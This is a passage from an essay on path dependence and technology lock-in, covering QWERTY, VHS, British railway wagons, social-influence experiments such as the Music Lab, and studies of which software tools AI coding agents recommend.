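Puffert's strongest candidate for third-degree path dependence is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. The historian Scott estimated that replacing these wagons with larger, modern ones under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. But collieries and others owned the wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons.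 Change came only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons because they suited small deliveries. Scott answered that few coal users benefited from small deliveries. Even if Scott is right, Puffert is not sure that the case qualifies as third-degree path dependence, since Scott did not calculate the cost of changing the regulations. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, even a large and visible waste counts as a market failure only once someone has shown that fixing it would cost less than the waste itself.

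### Is inefficiency the right test?

David replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had misunderstood the issue and that their third degree of path dependence is incoherent. He defines path dependence by the influence of remote events on the outcome. If teaching the Ideal keyboard first in typing schools would have led offices to use it today, then QWERTY's history is path-dependent, even if both layouts are equally fast. Proof that QWERTY is efficient would not refute this claim, just as proof that driving on the left is safe would not show that drivers were bound to choose it.

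Liebowitz and Margolis had grounds for reading David's 1985 article as a claim about inefficiency. He called QWERTY "the wrong system" and wrote that decentralised decision-making had kept it in place. If retraining really paid for itself in ten days, as the Navy's figure implied, the keyboard would be a clear case of third-degree path dependence. Puffert considers the remark about decentralised decision-making a minor part of the article, and thinks it may refer only to the difficulty of getting typists and offices to change together. That is a fair reading of David's purpose, but the Navy's figure made the story much more striking than his mechanism alone would have.

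Each side was therefore right about a different claim. Liebowitz and Margolis discredited the best-known evidence that people were using a much worse keyboard for no good reason, but they did not show that QWERTY would have won if touch typing had begun on another machine. Puffert adds that even a contest between equally good standards can matter a great deal to the firms involved. Sony lost a market that JVC and its partners gained, and the three degrees of path dependence do not account for that kind of loss. Even a first-degree case can be evidence that nudges work, if it shows that early events selected one of several acceptable standards.

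### What can a case establish if history ran only once?

Historians can sometimes rule out a cause by its date. Film rental, for example, could not have given VHS a lead it already had. Letters, sales records and school prospectuses can also show who knew what, and when. Historians can use this kind of evidence without rerunning history, and it could still establish who taught the first touch typists.

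It is harder to show that a different early event would have produced a different standard. Arthur expected exact causes to be hard to assign afterwards. He also defined small events as those that an observer's model leaves out, so many of them probably went unrecorded. Those that historians know about tend to have been recorded for some other reason, such as a newspaper's interest in typing contests or an engineer's later fame. Historians may therefore credit a well-documented event with a lead that came from many unrecorded choices.

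Several markets are more informative than one, provided they developed separately. If chance alone had decided between VHS and Betamax in three independent markets, the same format would have won all three one time in four. VHS's success in the United States, Europe and Japan is therefore only weak evidence that buyers' preferences decided the result. It is weaker still because the same manufacturers supplied all three markets and could watch one another's sales. Liebowitz and Margolis offer QWERTY's spread to other countries as evidence of its quality, but this evidence would be stronger if those countries had not been able to copy American machines and teaching.

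Railway gauge is the best comparison of this kind. Regions with access to the same engineering knowledge ended up with different gauges and kept them long after engineering opinion had changed. Some regions built later or across rougher ground, but these differences can't easily explain why so many gauges survived side by side. The variety is good evidence that several outcomes were possible and that early decisions helped select among them.

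Even a convincing case doesn't show how often small events decide a standard. Economists picked these examples because they looked like accidents or mistakes, and nobody has drawn a random sample of standards and traced the origin of each. Simulations such as Park's can model what might have happened instead, but their results depend on their assumptions. Laboratory experiments can repeat the same early market many times. In one series from 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which the market stayed with an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

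## Do early nudges last in controlled experiments?

VHS and Betamax competed only once, but an experimenter can start the same market several times. Suppose the experimenter randomly assigns people to separate groups, which all choose among the same options, and lets people see the earlier choices in their own group. If different options win in different groups, the cause must be chance and the way later choosers respond to earlier ones. If the same option wins everywhere, its quality is the better explanation. A further group, whose members can't see anyone else's choices, shows what people would pick on their own. The experimenter can also give an option a false early lead to separate the effect of popularity from that of hidden quality.

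### The Music Lab

The best-known experiment of this kind used pop songs. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers. Each could listen to any of 48 unknown songs by unknown bands, give it one to five stars, and then download it. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

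The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each participant. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

Social influence made success more unequal. In both versions, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and inequality was greater in the second version. Success also became less predictable. Salganik and colleagues measured this by averaging the difference in a song's market share between two worlds over all pairs of worlds and all songs. The average was higher than the difference between random halves of the independent group, and higher still in the second version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but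 almost any other result was possible.

This measure can rise even if every world ranks the songs in the same order. For example, a song might come first in two worlds but get 10 per cent of downloads in one and 15 per cent in the other. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt therefore split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half to test whether its ranking moved towards the independent group's over time. A correlation of 1 would mean that a world's ranking matched the independent group's perfectly.

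| | Earlier half | Later half | Later half if everyone chose independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Most popular songs first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The first two columns of figures average his results over the eight worlds. He concluded that the correction was nearly complete by the end. That is true of the first version, but in the second only about half of the gap had closed, and in one of its eight worlds the gap had widened.

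*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the same data and found that popularity affected which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This may explain why bad songs lost ground, since participants could learn most of what they needed to know about a song by listening for a few minutes. A firm can't test a record format that quickly, because the format's main faults may appear only after years of use.

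The order in which a website lists its options also matters. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues reported an experiment with science stories instead of songs in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017). They concluded that listing stories by estimated quality rather than popularity reduces unpredictability, and that social influence does not inherently make markets unpredictable.

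### Turning the rankings upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) deliberately favoured particular songs, which the original Music Lab had not done. Their further experiment had 12,207 participants. After participants had built up a true ranking, the researchers inverted it in two worlds. They swapped the download counts and list positions of the most and least popular songs, then of the second and second-last, and so on through 24 pairs.

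For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, because participants downloaded the promoted songs more often than they otherwise would have. But the very best songs recovered in the long run. Participants in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the list led them to songs they didn't like.

Van de Rijt reanalysed the same data pair by pair. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had favoured the song that independent listeners liked less, and that song's advantage shrank in both worlds in all 20. The contest between the top and bottom songs was the most lopsided, because the swap had put the best song at the end of a long list. Even so, among the later half of participants, the best song had 75 downloads to its rival's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

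These two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Salganik and Watts compared the songs' downloads with what they would have been without the swap and found a large effect. Van de Rijt looked at the direction of change and found that the effect was wearing off. The experiment ended too early to show whether the middling songs, which differ least in quality, would also have returned to their old places.

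### Arbitrary gifts on real websites

Participants in an artificial music market have little at stake. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, therefore gave arbitrary early successes to people on real websites. The four sites were Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects; Epinions, a review site; Wikipedia; and Change.org, a petition site (Healy, 2014, *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*).

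In an experiment on Kickstarter, researchers gave zero, one or four donations to projects that had none yet. According to Gaskell's *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*, 39 per cent of the projects without a gift later attracted a donation, compared with 70 per cent of those with one. Projects with four gifts drew 8.16 times as many donations as projects with none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects with one, and the 1.91-fold difference could be due to chance. The first gift therefore multiplied later donations by about four, more than the next three did together. The gifts had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goal.

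The pattern on Epinions was weaker. Good reviews that received four positive ratings from the researchers attracted 1.19 times as many further ratings as reviews that received none, but slightly fewer than reviews that received one.

On Kickstarter, a fourfold lead brought 1.91 times as many new donations. If a project's attractiveness grows as a power of its earlier donations, that implies a power of about 0.47. In the urn models, feedback that weak eventually leads to an even split between equally good options. The gifts helped most by giving a project its first donation, and much less by extending its lead.

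The petition experiment was inconclusive. The researchers added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions, and over two weeks these drew an average of 2.32 further signatures, against 1.74 for the rest, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own on economic inequality, which let them control the content much more closely. They gave each petition 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it.

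Many of the later signatures came from people who signed multiple petitions, including one who signed 321 of the 400. Without these repeat signers, petitions that started with 5 signatures drew an average of 0.47 later signatures, and those that started with 59 drew 0.81. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. The researchers estimate that it takes about 150 early signatures to produce one extra, whereas a bandwagon can sustain itself only if each signature brings in roughly one more. But the design deliberately left out one source of feedback, since no petition started with enough signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, where many more people would have seen it.

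A nudge's direction may also affect whether it lasts. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment involving more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing website, in which Muchnik and colleagues added votes at random. A false upvote made later upvotes more likely. A false downvote drew more downvotes, but it also drew enough upvotes to cancel them. Readers apparently corrected unfair downvotes more readily than unfair upvotes.

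### Early movers and party positions

Michael Macy and colleagues used parallel worlds to study political opinion in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). They asked American Democrats and Republicans about issues on which the parties had no established positions. In some worlds, participants could see how supporters of each party had answered so far, and in others they could not.

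Participants who could see earlier answers divided more sharply along party lines, but the side each party took varied from world to world. Democrats might favour a proposal in one world and oppose it in another, depending on what a few early participants happened to say. Someone who saw only one of these worlds could easily have attributed the division to the parties' deeper values.

This is the clearest experimental example of early movers selecting which of two opposite outcomes a group reaches, but the conditions favoured that result. Neither party had much reason to prefer either side, so no strong independent preference counteracted the early opinions. Participants may also have cared more about agreeing with their own party than music listeners care about matching strangers' downloads. Stating an opinion had no consequences for participants, so the experiment can't show whether the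 same divisions would survive a debate in which the answers did.

### Why false leads often disappear

A majority can shrink even as it influences the people who join. Van de Rijt gives an example in which only 15 per cent of people would choose option A on their own, but 95 per cent of early adopters happen to have chosen it. If the next people compromise halfway between their own preference and what they see, 55 per cent of them choose A. This is more than would have chosen it on their own, but A's overall share still falls because 55 per cent is below its current 95 per cent. The same happens in any urn model where an option attracts a smaller proportion of newcomers than it already holds. Later arrivals see a smaller majority and are less influenced by it.

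In earlier experiments, some of which are famous as demonstrations of conformity, he compared an option's existing share with its share of later choices:

| Experiment | Earlier choices favouring A | Later choices favouring A |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of a line, when everyone else gives the same wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same task, when one other person answers correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
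| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same task with a smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Rating two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Rating a wine tainted with vinegar against an untainted one | 88% | 17% |

In the urn task, each participant privately saw one ball, learned what earlier participants had guessed, and earned money for a correct answer. After several people have made the same guess, a rational participant should ignore the ball and copy them, so in theory a mistaken majority could last forever. But participants trusted their own ball more than they should have, so their guesses kept giving later participants new information.

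These experiments were too short to show the whole process, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 participants. They made seven choices between two options, such as wallpapers, pieces of music, fictional presidential candidates and ideas for helping the environment. When people had no information about others' choices, 31 to 41 per cent chose A. Most participants saw a running count that started with 100 to 138 false choices for A and 7 to 9 for B, which gave A about 93 per cent of the initial count.

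The first hundred people who saw this count chose A about half of the time. The next hundred chose it somewhat less often, and after that most people chose B. B ended up ahead in all seven cases, even with the false choices included. Over the whole run, people who saw the counts chose A 39 per cent of the time on average, against 37 per cent for those who did not, so the large false lead had changed very little by the end.

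Van de Rijt calls an option inferior if fewer than half of people would choose it on their own. A market that corrects itself in this sense returns to what people already preferred, which may not be what would serve them best.

Correction can also be very slow. Under the halfway rule in van de Rijt's example, the distance between A's share and 15 per cent is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices. If A starts with 95 of the first 100 choices, it loses its majority after about 520 choices in total. If people instead moved nine tenths of the way towards the share they saw, A would keep its majority until about 390,000 choices had been made. A market might easily end or change beyond recognition before then.

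### When people can't see the alternative

A's lead did last in an additional version of van de Rijt's experiment, which had 550 participants. Each newcomer saw only the options that two randomly chosen earlier adopters had picked. If both had picked the same one, the computer recorded that option as the newcomer's choice.

When A has 93 per cent of the market, both of those earlier adopters have picked A about 86 per cent of the time, and only about 13 per cent of newcomers get to compare the two options. If x is A's share and c is the probability that someone who sees both options picks A, the urn function is

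x² + 2x(1 − x)c.

This equals x when c is one half, so limited exposure alone turns the market into a Pólya urn, which preserves an early lead without enlarging it. A's share tends to grow if c is more than one half and shrink if c is less. In five of the seven cases, fewer than half of the people who saw both options picked A, so its lead should eventually have disappeared. In the other two, the candidates and the environmental ideas, 54 and 55 per cent picked A, and van de Rijt reports that the market locked in on A.

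These two cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because with 550 participants, 54 per cent is not clearly different from an even split, although 55 per cent probably is. But the change was large, since only 31 per cent had preferred that environmental idea when choosing independently. A likely reason is that limited exposure kept A's count high, so the people who did get a choice continued to see an overwhelming majority for A.

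### Platforms that gain value from their users

Van de Rijt selected only experiments in which popularity did not change what an option was worth. A song, for example, doesn't get better when a stranger downloads it. He expressly left open whether technologies with increasing returns would lock in. His results show that imitation is usually too weak to sustain a bad choice, but not that people would abandon an inferior railway gauge or record format, because someone who chooses a less popular one is at a real disadvantage.

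Hossain and Morgan's 2009 experiments come closer to that situation. Small groups of participants repeatedly chose between two platforms, and their earnings depended on who else joined the same one. The groups settled on the better platform even when the worse one had a first-mover advantage. This is direct evidence against the idea that increasing returns alone can trap people in an inferior standard.

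But the participants had good reason to expect one another to switch. They knew each platform's payoffs, could choose again in the next round, and risked little by switching. The ten firms described earlier escape an old standard under similar conditions, because each can count on the others to follow. Switching would be much harder for thousands of firms that have already converted their records and disagree about which format is better.

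### What makes an early lead last

If everyone moves the same fraction of the way from their own preference towards the market share they see, that share always returns to what it would be if people chose independently, however strong the influence. For an inferior option to stay ahead, people must respond more sharply to popularity. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos et al., 2024) reports such a response in several experiments, where the probability of choosing an option jumped once it became more popular than its rival. When the jump was large enough to outweigh the difference in quality, the market locked in on whichever option was ahead. When it was smaller, the market rarely locked in.

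A simple model by Mori and Hisakado shows how large the jump has to be. In it, some people copy whichever choice is leading, and the rest choose for themselves. When the worse option leads, copiers have the same effect as people who follow an adviser recommending it. The worse option therefore keeps its majority if the share of copiers exceeds the share of followers needed to cancel the better option's advantage. In the earlier calculation, that share was 17 per cent if 60 per cent of people would choose the better option on their own.

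This threshold helps to reconcile the experiments. In van de Rijt's seven choices, about 63 per cent of people preferred B on their own, so A needed about 21 per cent of people to follow the majority to keep its lead. In the first hundred, A's share of choices rose from 37 to about 50 per cent, as if roughly 21 per cent had followed the majority. But people responded to the size of A's lead and not just to the fact that it was ahead, so fewer followed as the lead shrank, and A lost support. The best songs in the Music Lab had a large advantage in quality and recovered, whereas Macy's participants had little reason to prefer either side of an issue, so a small amount of influence could decide the result.

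How many people follow others also depends on what they know about quality. Mori and Hisakado describe experiments in which participants answer quiz questions in turn and can see how many earlier participants chose each answer. Those who know the answer give it regardless of what others chose, and the rest tend to choose the majority's answer. On easy questions, the majority always ends up correct. On questions so hard that few people know the answer, the group can reach either of two stable outcomes, and early answers help determine which.

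The same reasoning applies to averages such as star ratings. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which each person's rating mixes a private opinion with the average so far. Early distortions disappear if the weight that people give to the average is unrelated to their own opinion. If people with low opinions are more easily influenced than people with high ones, the average settles permanently above the true one, even without any early accident.

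Early ratings can have lasting effects if people give the average more weight when it is further from their own view, perhaps because they suspect that their experience was unusual. Suppose that half of a hotel's guests privately rate it 0 and half rate it 1, and that the average so far is 0.8. If the guests who favor 1 keep to their own view and those who favor 0 copy the average, the next ratings will average 0.9, which pushes the overall average up. If the early average had been 0.2, the same guests would have pushed it down. This is a theoretical possibility, and an experiment is still needed to show how common such responses are.

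### A single push or continuing advice

Most of these experiments tested a single push. The researchers inverted a ranking once, made a few donations, or set a false starting count, then left later participants to respond to one another. Macy's early movers were not trying to favour a position. An adviser who keeps recommending the same option differs from a single push because each new recommendation counteracts the correction.

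Under the earlier rule, people compromise halfway between their own preference and the present market share. If 40 per cent would choose A on their own, a single push in favour of A, however large, leaves its long-run share at 40 per cent. If 10 per cent of newcomers keep following advice to choose A, its share settles at about 51 per cent, but drifts back towards 40 per cent once the advice stops. Kontalexi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fraudulent ratings. When their model has only one stable average, the effect of a few early fakes fades, and only a sustained supply has a lasting effect.

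The failure of a single push is therefore weak evidence about what repeated advice could do while it continues. Even if repeated advice worked, its effect might not last after the advice ended. That depends on whether the market has a second stable share that the advice can reach. An experimenter could test both by giving the same recommendation to a fixed fraction of newcomers in some worlds, withdrawing it at different times, and following every world until its shares stopped changing.

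## Do AI systems recommend the same options to everyone?

An adviser can keep an option ahead where the effect of a single recommendation would fade, but only if its recommendations are consistent. Researchers have measured this consistency best for software tools. Programmers often ask AI systems for working code without saying which tools to use, and the code shows which ones the system picked, so researchers can send the same request many times and count the choices. The systems in these studies run on large language models, which learn to write text and code from very large collections of both.

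### Favourite libraries and languages

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) first tested which libraries, or packages of ready-made code, eight models from six developers would use. Each model wrote Python code three times for each of 525 tasks whose descriptions named no library. All eight used NumPy (for numerical work), pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts) more than any other libraries. This is partly because many of the tasks involved calculations or charts, but models also used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it.

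Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries, which Twist and colleagues interpret as a lack of diversity. This is weak evidence, because the reference solutions used only 34. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, which could have encouraged them to use unnecessary ones, although other wordings gave similar results.

Open-ended projects are a better test because several libraries would work. The models wrote the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. For a database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy at least 99 times. For a deep learning project, five of the models used TensorFlow in 85 to 100 per cent of their responses, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a rival library, PyTorch, every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the same developer as Sonnet, used TensorFlow 75 per cent of the time and PyTorch 25 per cent. Each model was fairly consistent across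 its own responses, but the models agreed with one another only on some projects.

Some of this consistency may come from a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The openly available models had lower default temperatures than the commercial ones and varied less in their choices.

Twist and colleagues tested the choice of programming language with five projects that Python suits poorly, including a low-latency trading platform and a system-level application. Compiled languages such as C++ and Rust generally run faster and give more control over memory. The models still used Python in 58 per cent of cases and never used Rust. Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since the request was for initial code and Python is good for quick prototypes. Python is harder to defend as the usual answer when the user has asked for high performance.

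The models also ranked the best languages and libraries for each project, but these rankings poorly predicted what the models then used. Surveying only a model's stated preferences may therefore miss what it chooses for people who leave the decision to it.

### Which languages do models write well?

A model might favour popular languages because it writes them better. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared success rates on 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programming solutions automatically. Five models attempted every problem in Python, C++, C, Java, JavaScript, Go, Rust, Erlang and Racket, producing 135,495 solutions. A solution counted as a success only if the website accepted it on the first submission.

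DeepSeek-V3 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in Python, 71.2 per cent in Rust and 24.3 per cent in Erlang, a niche language. Gu and colleagues see a "Matthew effect", in which already popular languages get better AI support, which makes them more attractive. However, success rates in Go and Rust were nearly as high as in the mainstream languages, so the disadvantage falls mainly on languages with very little public code. The average gaps in the paper's summary table do not match simple averages of the rates for individual languages, so it is safer to rely on the individual rates.

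Gu and colleagues also tested frameworks, which provide the basic structure of an application. They had AI programming assistants build 17 ordinary applications, such as a cinema booking system, six times, each with a different combination of frameworks. These combinations ranged from the popular Vue and Spring Boot to the newer SolidJS and Actix. Other tasks compared mainstream tools with specialised ones that might suit the job better, such as Node.js versus Go and Rust for a real-time chat service. The assistants, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, succeeded significantly more often with mainstream frameworks.

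In all these tests the researchers named the language or framework in advance, so the results measure how well a model can use it, not which one the model would choose. DeepSeek-V3 did only 8.6 percentage points worse in Rust than in Python, but none of the models that Twist and colleagues tested ever chose Rust. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but poor ability alone seems unlikely to explain this.

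If more public code leads to better AI support, that support is another source of increasing returns, because a new programmer who relies on AI gains from choosing a language that many others have already used. The size of this gain in 2026 is uncertain because newer models have superseded every model in both studies.

### Agreement between one company's models

The most detailed evidence from 2026 concerns coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit a project's files, install tools and run the code. An agent may install the tool it recommends, so its recommendation can take effect immediately. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) examines Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. Ong and Vikati work at Amplifying, which sells private benchmarks to makers of programming tools.

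Ong and Vikati tested three Claude models with 100 prompts that named no tool, such as "i need a database, what should i use". They ran the prompts on four small new projects, three times each, and collected 2,430 responses. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 of these. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, made up 94 per cent of the picks in its category. Stripe made up 91 per cent of the picks for payments, and shadcn/ui made up 90 per cent for interface components.

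The type of project mattered more than the wording of the question. Five phrasings of the same request gave the same favourite about 76 per cent of the time. Claude Code always recommended the hosting company Vercel for putting a JavaScript web application online, but usually recommended Railway for a Python one. Most of these tools compete within one programming language, so an average over all programmers would understate how consistent the advice is for people facing the same choice.

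After separating the programming languages, Ong and Vikati report that the three models shared a favourite in 18 of 20 categories. Their breakdown by project suggests less agreement. The models shared a favourite in 38 of the 54 combinations of project and category, or 70 per cent.

In June 2026 Amplifying repeated the prompts with newer models. The table combines the earlier results with those in Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* and lists the models from oldest to newest. Drizzle is a tool for connecting JavaScript programs to a database, and a cache stores data that a program will soon need again.

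| Share of picks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle, in the one project that tested it | 21% | 60% | 100% | 93% |
| Custom code for a cache | 0% | 27% | 33% | 57% |
| Custom code in all categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

Drizzle's gains came from Prisma, whose share of picks fell from 79 per cent to zero between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The counts are small (Fable 5 picked Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once), but the change is too large to be noise. Fable 5 also had a different favourite from the February survey in six of the 19 categories that Amplifying compared. Advice that changes this quickly can select a lasting standard only if the favoured tool builds a large enough lead before the next model arrives.

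The growth of custom code weakens the argument for lock-in in another way. When an agent writes its own cache, it adds no user to any shared product, so the choice between products is postponed. The agent may still influence that choice. For 53 of its 163 custom solutions, Fable 5 named a product that could replace the custom code, either in the code or in its summary, and it named Redis for all 16 custom caches.

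Even two models from the same period do not give identical advice. On 248 shared prompts, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed 95 per cent of the time on whether to write custom code or use an existing product, but only 80 per cent of the time on the exact choice.

### Disagreement between companies

People who use different companies' agents hear more varied advice. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave 60 prompts in 12 categories to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and to OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.3. Both worked on the same five projects and answered every applicable prompt three times. Some of their favourites were:

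| Category | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Running JavaScript outside a browser | Bun (63%) | Node.js (50%) |
| Running code on servers close to users | Vercel Edge (24%) | Cloudflare Workers (49%) |
| Text messages and notifications | Twilio (59%) | Custom code (27%) |
| Search | PostgreSQL (37%) | Custom code (31%) |
| Switching features on and off | Custom code (41%) | Custom code (40%) |
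| Collecting log records | Grafana (32%) | Grafana (43%) |

The agents had the same favourite in seven of the 12 categories. In six of those it was custom code, and in the seventh it was Grafana. These results probably understate how much the agents agree across software as a whole. Ong left out payments and automatic testing, where Claude Code had leaned most heavily towards one product. Ong also included two categories because OpenAI or Anthropic had bought a company that competes in them.

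A marketing company called Armature ran a larger comparison, which Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) summarises. Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Cursor, all chose the same supplier in only 42 per cent of cases. When asked to add a voice assistant, Claude Code used Twilio, Codex used an OpenAI service and Cursor used Vapi. For payments, the agents still chose Stripe nine times in ten. These figures call for some caution because Armature published fewer than a third of its sessions and sells services that help products get picked by agents.

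Counting suppliers can also exaggerate disagreement between agents. Armature reports that Neon won 66 per cent of database choices, whereas Amplifying treats Neon as one of several companies that host the PostgreSQL database. Two agents that recommend different hosts for PostgreSQL still agree on the technology. The technology is more likely than the host to become a lasting standard, because moving a PostgreSQL database to another host is usually easier than replacing PostgreSQL.

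When agents do disagree, their effects partly cancel. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), a slide version of Ong's study, gives the full shares for JavaScript. Claude Code picked Bun 63 per cent of the time and Node.js 10 per cent, a net lean of 53 points towards Bun. Codex picked Bun 13 per cent of the time and Node.js 50 per cent, a net lean of 37 points towards Node.js. If both agents had the same number of followers, the combined lean towards Bun would be only 8 points.

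Suppose that 10 per cent of adopters follow an agent's advice and that either option locks in once it is 20 adopters ahead. Everyone else splits evenly between the two options, as do followers whose agent recommends neither. If all the followers use Claude Code, Bun locks in 89 per cent of the time. If half use Codex instead, Bun's chance falls to 58 per cent. The agents' market shares can therefore matter as much as the strength of their preferences.

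The figures for Bun come from only 30 responses per agent, and picking Bun doesn't always mean switching to it completely. In one response that Ong counted for Bun, Claude Code recommended it mainly for installing packages faster and noted that the application's server would still run on Node.js.

### Cloud providers

Cloud companies rent out the servers on which most of this software runs, and switching providers can be expensive. Twist and colleagues became interested in tool preferences partly because Zhang and colleagues (2025) had found that models tend to favour particular cloud services.

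Ong's comparison suggests that the favoured provider depends on the agent. For running code close to users, Codex chose Cloudflare Workers in 49 per cent of responses, while Claude Code chose it in 9 per cent. Claude Code leaned towards Vercel, though less strongly than Codex leaned towards Cloudflare.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest traditional providers, got no main recommendations for putting an application online in Ong and Vikati's survey. Claude Code mentioned Amazon's Amplify service 24 times but never recommended it, even as a second choice. Amazon's S3 was still the most common pick for storing files. But the survey used small new projects, for which Vercel and Railway are convenient. In Armature's tests, which included requests written as if by engineers at large companies, a Microsoft service led for email in Java projects. An agent's preferences in a start-up's first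 project may therefore be a poor guide to what it would recommend to a bank.

Some agents come with a default hosting provider. Amplifying (2026) reports that Dots, an OpenAI agent, builds applications by default on OpenAI's platform, which runs on Cloudflare, instead of using outside services. A user who accepts this default may never compare providers.

### Where a shared lean comes from

Models learn from public code, in which some languages are far more common than others. Gu and colleagues note that Python makes up nearly 40 per cent of StarCoder, a well-known training collection. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, calls training data the biggest influence on which tools agents choose and argues that models tend towards whatever is most common in it. This can explain why models from different companies, trained on much the same public code, recommend similar options.

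Yet in his own results, the most common tool didn't always win. Redux, Express and Jest are older JavaScript tools with large followings, but in the February survey Claude Code never made Redux or Express its main choice and picked Jest only 4 per cent of the time. Twist and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in earlier models, which favoured established libraries over fast-growing ones. Wide use therefore doesn't guarantee that the next model will recommend a tool.

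Ong attributes the shift towards newer tools to more recent training data. That may be part of the explanation, but Amplifying gives the same latest training date, August 2025, for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Prisma disappeared from the picks between these models. Newer data alone can't explain that, although the models could have learned from different mixtures of data.

After the initial training, developers tune a model with further examples and feedback. Ong and Vikati suggest that tuning accounts for many of the differences between Claude models. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this, because a test would need versions of one model that differ only in tuning. If tuning is the cause, a developer could change a recommendation much faster than the stock of public code would change.

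**Instructions and surroundings.** A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Ong examined published copies of the prompts for Claude Code and Codex and found no preferred frameworks in them. Claude Code's prompt includes an instruction to follow the existing project's conventions and libraries. In an established project, this favours the installed base, because the agent keeps building on the tools already in use. An empty project has nothing to follow, so the model's own tendencies have the most influence on the early choices that later work will copy.

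OpenAI's guide to prompting GPT-5 suggests particular tools, including Next.js, Tailwind and shadcn/ui, and programmers may copy such suggestions into their instructions. When Amplifying compared two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, with Claude Sonnet 5, it got different choices when it asked the same questions in English and in Chinese.

**Commercial ties.** OpenAI owns Statsig, a service for switching features on and off, and Anthropic owns Bun. Codex made Statsig its main choice in 27 per cent of the relevant responses, while Claude Code mentioned it in 28 per cent but never as its main choice. Claude Code favoured Bun more than Codex did. Ong warns that these results don't prove deliberate steering, because documentation, training data and familiarity could produce the same pattern.

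The dates partly support his caution. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, four months after the latest training date that Amplifying gives for Opus 4.6, so the initial training couldn't have taught the model about the purchase, although later tuning or instructions could have. A company might also buy a tool because its own products already rely on it. A better test would compare an agent's picks shortly before and after a purchase, with everything else unchanged.

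Tool makers can also influence agents without owning one. Many publish documentation for AI systems to read, or "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent can load when needed. The sign-up process can matter too. In one project, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because Supabase, the obvious product, required an account and access keys that only a person could create. If Supabase removed that step, agents might choose it more often without any change in the model.

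### When the user names the tool

In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, doubts that AI systems still work well only with tools that were common in their training data. If they did, people who chose something new would lose much of the benefit of AI. Willison had expected coding agents to push him towards established technology, but he found that recent agents work well with tools he has only just written, provided he first tells them to read the instructions. In projects with private or very new libraries, agents study the existing code, test their own work and correct what fails.

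This is one experienced programmer's account, not a controlled comparison, and he knows his tools well enough to notice mistakes. But it points to an important limit on the results of Gu and colleagues. In their LeetCode test, each model had a single attempt and no documentation, whereas an agent can look things up and try again. An agent that can learn a tool from its manual reduces the advantage that popular tools get from training data. It should also make switching tools easier, since the agent can do some of the relearning.

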